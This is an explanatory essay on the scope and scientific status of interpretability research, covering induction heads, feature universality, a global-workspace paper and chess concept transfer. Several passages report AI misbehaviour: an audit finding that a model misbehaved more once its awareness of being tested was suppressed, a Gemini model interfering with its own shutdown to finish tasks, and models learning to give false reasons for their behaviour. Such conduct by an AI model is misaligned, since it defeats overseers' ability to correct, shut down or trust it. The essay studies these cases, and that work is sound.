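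The tool came from interpretability, but the auditors used it for evaluation, to estimate how often the model would misbehave if it didn't classify the situation as a test. More realistic tests could in principle provide the same estimate, but they become harder to write as models get better at detecting them. Behavioural methods may therefore be a poor substitute for examining internals here.

The 8% figure is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users. Part of the rise could come from the disturbance that steering causes, as the poor results of honesty steering in *AuditBench* suggest. Subtracting random directions of the same size is the natural way to check this. Still, the audit showed that the original score of zero depended on something that could not be learned from the score alone.

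### "Mechanistic" as the name of a community

The word "mechanistic" is too ambiguous to distinguish interpretability, or even its most distinctive part, from other work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of it. The narrowest covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a broader one covers any research on a network's internals. People also use the word for any work by members of a particular community, and some now use it for interpretability research in general.

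The third use developed after Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Most interpretability researchers then worked on image networks and relied on those maps. His group turned to language models in 2021, and many newcomers who had become interested through AI safety followed. By then, researchers in natural language processing had spent years studying the neurons, attention heads and activations of language models, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers mostly built their own community instead of joining the existing one, and repeated some of its debates, such as whether a correlation found by a probe is evidence of causation. Saphra and Wiegreffe think money and social standing later encouraged the older community to adopt the newcomers' label.

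Two researchers can train the same probe on the same model, and only one of them will be described as doing mechanistic interpretability. The technical meaning of "mechanistic" is more useful, but it can become too narrow. Some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it traces a cause all the way from input to output. By that standard, even induction heads, the copying heads that the field counts among its main discoveries, are only part of a mechanistic explanation.

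### Criteria for telling the activities apart

The following table compares interpretability with evaluation and three ordinary machine-learning practices. In an ablation study, as the term is used here, engineers leave a component out of the design, train a new model without it, and compare the results. This differs from ablating part of a network that has already been trained.

| Activity | Question | Object | Usual evidence | What would count as failure |
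|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What does the model do, and how well? | A trained model's behaviour | Scores on chosen inputs | The score doesn't reflect how the model behaves in use |
| Interpretability | Why does the model behave this way? | A trained model, usually its internals | Interventions, activations, weights and behaviour | An intervention has a result that the explanation rules out |
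| Ablation study | Does this part of the design help? | A training recipe | Scores of models trained with and without the part | The difference is no larger than between two runs of the same recipe |
| Error analysis | Which inputs does the model get wrong, and what do they share? | A collection of mistakes | Mistakes sorted into types | The types don't predict new mistakes |
| Debugging | How can we remove this fault? | The whole system, including data and code | Tests before and after a change | The fault returns, or the repair causes another |

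The best way to distinguish interpretability is by the claim a researcher makes. Research counts as interpretability if it says why a trained model behaves as it does, and it succeeds or fails by whether that explanation is true. The researcher's tools are a poor guide, since Anthropic's auditors used a steering vector to get a better score. The researcher's access to the model is a poor guide too, because Zhong and colleagues used a network's outputs to support a claim about its algorithm.

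This definition is broad enough to include Bob, who explained a model's mistakes by looking at photographs. That would be a problem if anyone used Bob's success to argue for more research on circuits. Measuring the contribution of specialised tools separately, as the auditing benchmarks do, avoids this problem. Access still matters under this definition because it determines which explanations a researcher can test. For example, someone who can only send messages to a model can't check whether deleting an attention head would change its answer.

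### Hard cases

A probe that serves only as an alarm resembles interpretability because it reads a model's activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) compares two kinds of probe that predict an AI agent's tool-use decisions, one reading raw activations and the other reading SAE features. The raw-activation probes predicted better on every measure reported. The paper's monitoring system nevertheless uses SAE features, chosen so that people could inspect a warning and look for its cause, especially in fields such as finance.

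If a company only wants an alarm that goes off at the right times, it should use a probe on the model's raw activations and judge it by its missed cases and false alarms, which is evaluation using activations. An engineer who says that the agent called a tool because a certain feature was active is making an interpretability claim, and needs an intervention to support it. A readable label on the feature makes the claim easier to state but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

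An ablation study that retrains a model without a component is usually ordinary machine-learning practice rather than interpretability. The new network may learn to do the task in a different way, so its score doesn't show what the component did in the old one. Suppose engineers replaced the attention in Zhong and colleagues' addition network with equal weights, retrained it, and found that it still added perfectly. They could conclude that the design doesn't need ordinary attention, but not that the original network made no use of it.

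Yet retraining can also support an explanation. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with amounts of attention ranging from none to full, and used their measures to classify the method each had learned. Among the networks that added perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, those with little attention mostly looked like Pizzas and those with more looked like Clocks. The switch happened at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Comparing accuracies would have shown no effect, because all these networks scored 100%. The experiment resembled an ablation study, but its purpose was to find out why training produces one mechanism and not another.

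Google DeepMind's study of a Gemini model that resisted shutdown is the hardest case for anyone who defines interpretability by access. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the model learned partway through a series of tasks that the computer would soon shut down, and it sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that it could finish. Some people saw this as a sign of self-preservation. The DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they rewrote the prompt to say clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the tasks, the resistance disappeared.

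They explained the behaviour and tested the explanation without examining weights or activations. They had to test it by changing the prompt, because a model can give false reasons for its behaviour, as some models in *Pando* learned to do. If self-preservation had been the model's overriding goal, a clearer instruction should not have made it stop resisting so easily. This counts as an explanation by Woodward's standard, since it identifies something that would have changed the outcome, though it leaves out the mechanism that Craver's standard requires. Researchers would still have a reason to examine the model's internals if they wanted to know how it weighed the two instructions, or whether it would weigh them the same way in an untested situation.

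## Whether interpretability findings are scientific discoveries

Google DeepMind's explanation of why a Gemini model resisted shutdown concerns one version of one product, which Google will eventually withdraw. So a critic can accept that interpretability research explains models, and sometimes improves them, but still argue that it discovers nothing general.

The strongest version of this complaint compares neural networks with the things scientists usually study. Electrons existed before anyone looked for them, and what physicists learn about one electron holds for all the others. But people make neural networks, and companies replace the leading ones within months. Any regularities in a network may come from its makers' choices of architecture and training data, so there may be no laws of networks to find. On this view, interpretability researchers are carefully documenting particular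 systems that will soon be replaced.

Some of the field's founders have had the same worry. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) ask readers to imagine a world where every species has cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might give up on cells in general and study a few important species. If neural networks differ that much from one another, researchers would have to study a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

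### Whether an artefact can be an object of science

The weakest part of the complaint is the objection that people make networks. Engineers choose the training procedure but not the circuits that result from it, so it is reasonable to compare networks to organisms, as *Zoom In* does. It proposes to study a network as biologists study an organism, by making empirical claims that could turn out to be false. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

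Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that networks are grown rather than built, and they call interpretability "the strange science". An interpretability researcher has all the equations from the start but still has to make observations, whereas a physicist observes the weather and looks for equations that describe it.

The word "grown" is a little misleading, since engineers also choose the training data and keep adjusting the model until it behaves as the company wants. In this respect a network is more like maize or a laboratory mouse than a wild animal, though geneticists have still learned a great deal from studying maize and mice.

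Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, defended the study of artefacts in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He described an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its parts and their organisation) and an outer environment (its surroundings). How well the two fit is an empirical question. One of his examples was early time-sharing computers, which let many people use a machine at once. Their designers knew every component but couldn't predict how the whole system would behave, so they had to build it and observe it.

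Simon also noticed that a well-adapted system's behaviour mostly reflects its task, and that its inner structure shows mainly when the system reaches its limits. This complicates interpretability, because if ten networks develop the same feature, the cause may be the photographs they all learned from, and researchers may have learned more about photographs than about networks.

*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) compares how people come to understand things in nine disciplines, including the engineering sciences. Engineers had to explain why boilers exploded long before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. They break a machine down into functions, and they value an explanation of a failure for its "redesign utility", the paper's term for helping people change the design so that the failure doesn't happen again. The explanation that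 led Darcet and colleagues to add register tokens to vision transformers had this quality.

De Regt and colleagues hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they know how to use, and when the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. One sign that they know how to use a theory is that they can see its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. The clock account of modular addition meets this standard, because anyone who understands it can tell that a network with only one frequency left will confuse answers whose angles are close together. Nobody has a theory like this for a whole language model, so the comparison with engineering shows that interpretability could be a science of artefacts but not how much it has discovered.

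### Facts about a single model

A fact about a single object can be worth discovering. When geologists date an eruption, they learn about one volcano, but that knowledge matters to the people who live below it. Anthropic's auditors found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when they suppressed its awareness of being tested. That finding mattered because many people would use the model, whether or not other models work the same way.

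Some facts found in one model also hold in others. Companies often turn one base model into several products, and a circuit in the base model may remain in all of them. A finding about a single network can also refute a general claim. For example, researchers showed that one network adds using trigonometry, which refuted the claim that nobody could ever recover an algorithm from trained weights.

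The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) propose a stricter standard for "discovery" in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They argue that a scientific discovery requires people to understand how a model works and to connect what it has learned with existing knowledge. Without that connection, people would have only a "contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements". Most neuron labels don't meet this standard because, although they may be true and useful, they don't yet bear on any wider question.

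### Induction heads

Induction heads, which copy words from earlier in the text, are probably the field's best candidate for a general discovery about language models, and they have inspired new architectures. Their usual mechanism needs two layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each word with the identity of the word before it. If the text contains "Zeiler and Fergus", that head marks "Fergus" as following "and". When the model reaches "Zeiler and" again, a head in a later layer finds the word with that mark, "Fergus", and copies it.

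Researchers at Anthropic worked this out in 2021, in small transformers made only of attention layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, looks for the same heads in 34 language models at many stages of training. It proposes that induction heads provide most of a model's in-context learning, which it measures by how much better the model predicts words late in a text than words near the beginning.

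In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved suddenly early in training, just as the induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no sudden improvement. When the experimenters changed the attention so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved suddenly too. In small models, removing the heads destroyed much of the in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence was only correlational.

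Other teams have since tested the claim on models that the discoverers hadn't studied. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), disabled the few per cent of heads that behaved most like induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, close to the level of guessing. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), examined twelve models and found less support for the claim. When a model has to infer a task from a few examples, it relies mainly on a different kind of head, which carries a compact representation of the task. This is especially true of larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

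The findings about induction heads and their mechanism have held up well. The claim that these heads account for most in-context learning now looks too strong, or true only of some kinds of in-context learning. Many respected findings in biology have a similar history.

### Features that recur across models

The evidence about features is more mixed. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, along with neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, but acknowledges that its evidence for recurrence was anecdotal. It also explains that different features can have correlated activations. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, respond to many of the same photographs. To show that the same feature has formed twice, researchers would also need to find similar connections leading to it.

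*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports a fairly strict test of whether the same neurons appear in five networks that differed only in their random starting values. Only 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other networks, though most of the neurons that did had a clear interpretation. Single neurons may be the wrong thing to compare, because two networks can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons.

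Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to solve this problem, but they introduce variation of their own. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same model's activations from different random starting points. In a large SAE for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features reappeared when the starting point changed. So when two models have different SAE features, the difference may come from the models or from the SAE training.

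Algorithms seem to recur more reliably than the components that carry them out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The attention heads performing a given function changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same, and it appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. All these models came from one team and were trained on the same data, so the consistency may not extend to less closely related models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* mentions a similarity between networks that differ more. Large language models place numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, much as small networks trained on addition use circles. Even so, the dispute over group multiplication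 shows that experts can disagree about the algorithm in networks trained on the same task.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suggested a harder test in 2020. If researchers found a feature in artificial networks and biologists later found it in an animal, that would be "extremely strong evidence" that features are universal. They named texture-boundary neurons as a candidate. In *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2023), Ding and colleagues reported neurons that respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their visual field and to a texture in another. These neurons could help a mouse detect texture boundaries. Olah has since cited this as a feature found first in artificial networks and then in mice.

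This result is remarkable if the two kinds of neuron are really the same, though similar responses don't prove that similar circuits produce them. Simon's argument also applies here, because mice and image networks both have to make sense of scenes full of objects against blurred backgrounds, and the shared solution may come from the scenes. That would still be a general fact, but partly one about vision. The result also concerns only one feature, far short of the "periodic table of visual features" that *Zoom In* imagines.

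### The global-workspace paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) reports that a small part of a language model's activations holds the concepts that the model can put into words and reason with. The name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and we become aware of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that many specialised processes can read.

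To find such a workspace, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to an activation now would affect what the model says now or later. Let h be the activation at some layer and word, and let h_final be the activation at the last layer, at the same word or any later one. The lens averages the effect of one on the other over many positions in a thousand texts:

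J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model already has a matrix W that turns its last activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. To read an earlier activation, the researchers skip the layers in between:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The result is a list of words, ranked by how strongly the activation pushes the model to output them on average across many contexts. Averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to output words for, and filters out effects that occur in only one context.

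The lens also gives each word its own direction in activation space, so researchers can swap one concept for another. If an activation has 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby", they change these to 0.5 and 3 and leave the rest of the activation alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think of a sport and silently chose soccer. Swapping soccer with rugby in this way made it answer "Rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions had a special role or whether any representation of rugby would have worked. They recorded the model's full activation pattern for each concept and split it into the part the lens directions could describe and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They then repeated the swaps with each part, scaling both to the same size.

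| What the researchers swapped | Swaps that put the new concept among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept's own pattern | 59% |
| Remainder of the pattern | 5% |

When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

These numbers are less surprising than they look, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. Changes along those directions should therefore affect its words, and the paper acknowledges that some relationship holds by construction. Tasks in which the concept is never the next word provide better evidence. In one, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones,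 though neither word appeared in the output.

Another experiment separates deliberate use of a concept from routine use. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked for the country's currency before the euro, the model answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The information that guides routine writing must therefore lie at least partly outside the directions the researchers changed. Removing the strongest lens concepts left most of the model's basic abilities intact but impaired its performance on tasks that needed flexible reasoning.

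### How outsiders received it

Anthropic invited several experts to comment before publication. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), but list important differences from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace by sending signals round in loops, which a transformer doesn't do within a single pass. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the evidence for this in Claude is still incomplete. Claude also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although a later analysis grouped these into about six coherent ideas.

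In a separate commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, find the case for a workspace inconclusive. In the original theory, the workspace connects separate modules that each do a sophisticated job, and nobody has shown that language models contain such modules. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

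Nanda's commentary is the most useful on whether the findings generalize, because he and two colleagues tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different company. Gurnee and colleagues had checked their key results on three Claude models, all made by one company. On Qwen, swaps changed the model's reports in the right direction, though weakly. Tests on concepts in several languages and on spelling mistakes succeeded, but tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because Qwen is less capable or because Nanda's team made mistakes.

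A test on facts that require two steps was harder to interpret. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then Paris. If "France" is a real intermediate step, swapping it at the right layers should change the answer more effectively than swapping "Paris". This happened in Claude, but in Qwen swapping the final answer always worked better, so the "France" swap may have appeared to work because "France" and "Paris" have similar representations.

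Nanda considers the core claim replicated. In his version, models have a working memory for intermediate results, and the lens gives a rough view of it. He is less sure about the finer details, suspects some may not hold for other models, and takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain. He says he had expected such a memory to exist, so a more sceptical reader may want stronger evidence. The working memory looks like a promising general finding with one partial replication so far, but the name "global workspace" is more doubtful.

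### Learning about the world from a model

Interpretability might also produce discoveries about subjects other than networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system that does better at a scientific task than any tool people have designed probably represents something about the world that people don't know. A network that predicts how proteins fold, for example, may have learned something about proteins that biologists could extract. The network would then be a scientific instrument, like a telescope, and what biologists learned from it would still hold after a newer network replaced it.

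The clearest attempt used AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker network played more like AlphaZero after training on positions that illustrated the concept it represented, and if that concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

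Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study gave short tests to only four grandmasters, so it can't establish the size of the effect. Without a comparison group, some of the gain could come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The concepts also have no agreed names, so it is hard to say exactly what the grandmasters learned. Still, grandmasters are among the people least likely to improve at chess by looking at a few dozen positions. The study is reasonable evidence that people can learn something new from a network's internals, but it needs to be repeated with more people.

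The problems in biology are more important, but the evidence of discovery is weaker so far. Goodfire reports that it can recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA. Biologists already knew the tree, so this result tests the method but isn't a discovery about evolution. Goodfire sells interpretability research, and it cites no outside confirmation in its essay. Related species have similar DNA, so even a network with random weights might reproduce part of the tree. Comparing Evo 2 with such a network would show how much Evo 2 had learned.

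Elana Simon and James Zou came closer to testing for new information in *InterPLM* (2025), where they trained SAEs on a protein model. One feature was active on a known type of protein motif, and also on a protein for which their reference database listed no such motif. A different database did list it, so the finding had outside confirmation but was not new. In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that models chemical marks on DNA, announced a possible new marker for Alzheimer's disease. They found that one of Prima Mente's models relied on the lengths of DNA fragments in patients' blood. The evidence comes from the companies themselves, and other laboratories would have to find the same pattern in new patients before doctors could use it.

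This confirmation is necessary because intervening on a network cannot establish the connection to existing knowledge that Gambhir and colleagues require. A researcher could prove that a model uses fragment length and still be wrong about Alzheimer's if, for example, the hospital that treated most of the patients stored its blood samples differently.

### Whether the field lacks a paradigm

Interpretability researchers often excuse their field's disagreements by citing Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that a mature science has a paradigm, which includes past achievements that everyone accepts as examples of good work. Scientists learn from these which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue about fundamentals, and each researcher has to start more or less from the beginning.

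*Zoom In* found this description "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability in 2020, when researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. Many of these disagreements remain. Goodfire's claims in 2026 reopened the question of whether single neurons are the right unit of analysis, and researchers still argue about whether to judge a method by benchmarks or by whether its findings are true. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, young fields should also be careful with summary statistics. Researchers in mature fields know which numbers to trust, while those in a new field can easily adopt one that hides what they are trying to study, as happened with the reconstruction score for SAEs.

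But the description fits less well than it did. Most researchers now use the same interventions, and newcomers learn the field from shared examples such as induction heads and modular addition. These are the kind of exemplary achievements Kuhn had in mind, though neither provides a method for explaining a whole language model.

Kuhn's theory doesn't help much in deciding whether interpretability findings are discoveries, because a field can make discoveries without a paradigm. His own example of a field without one was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when Stephen Gray discovered that some materials conduct electricity and others don't. A field that lacks a paradigm also won't necessarily develop one. *Zoom In* describes how microscopes failed to catch on as scientific tools for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he had seen, including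 the first picture of a cell. But phrenologists also published careful drawings, and phrenology never became a science.

### Predicting a model nobody has examined

The critic's complaint about generality would be much weaker if researchers could predict what they will find in a model before they examine it. Sharkey and colleagues already define understanding a network partly as successfully predicting its behaviour, and they list predicting when a model will learn a specific ability as one of the field's goals.

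Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggests looking for exceptions to large-scale theories. For example, the ideal gas law works until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen requires a theory of molecules. For language models, the large-scale theory is scaling laws, which are smooth curves relating a model's loss to the computing power used to train it. One of the original curves has a bump where the best models go from one layer to two. After seeing the bump, Olah offered a good explanation for it, which is that it was probably caused by induction heads, since they normally need two layers.

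The one-layer experiment of Olsson, Elhage and colleagues comes closer to a real forecast. Their account implied that one-layer models, which otherwise lacked a sudden improvement, would show one if their attention was changed in a particular way, and they did. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction: if a model reasons with the same representations that it would use to speak, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. Its behaviour did improve without interruptions, and removing the newly trained concepts from its activations mostly reversed the improvement. Nanda points out that several other theories of how language models work could have suggested the same experiment, so its success is only weak evidence for this theory over the others.

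A more convincing test would use a new model from a different company, preferably with a different design and training data. Before anyone examined the model, researchers would publish predictions about it, such as which layers hold the working memory, how many concepts that memory contains and how often a swap changes the answer. They would also predict a behaviour that nobody had yet tested for. Another team, with access only to the model's outputs and to results from earlier models, would make its own predictions about that behaviour. This comparison is needed because successive language models resemble one another, so anyone can predict that the next one will probably do what the last one did.
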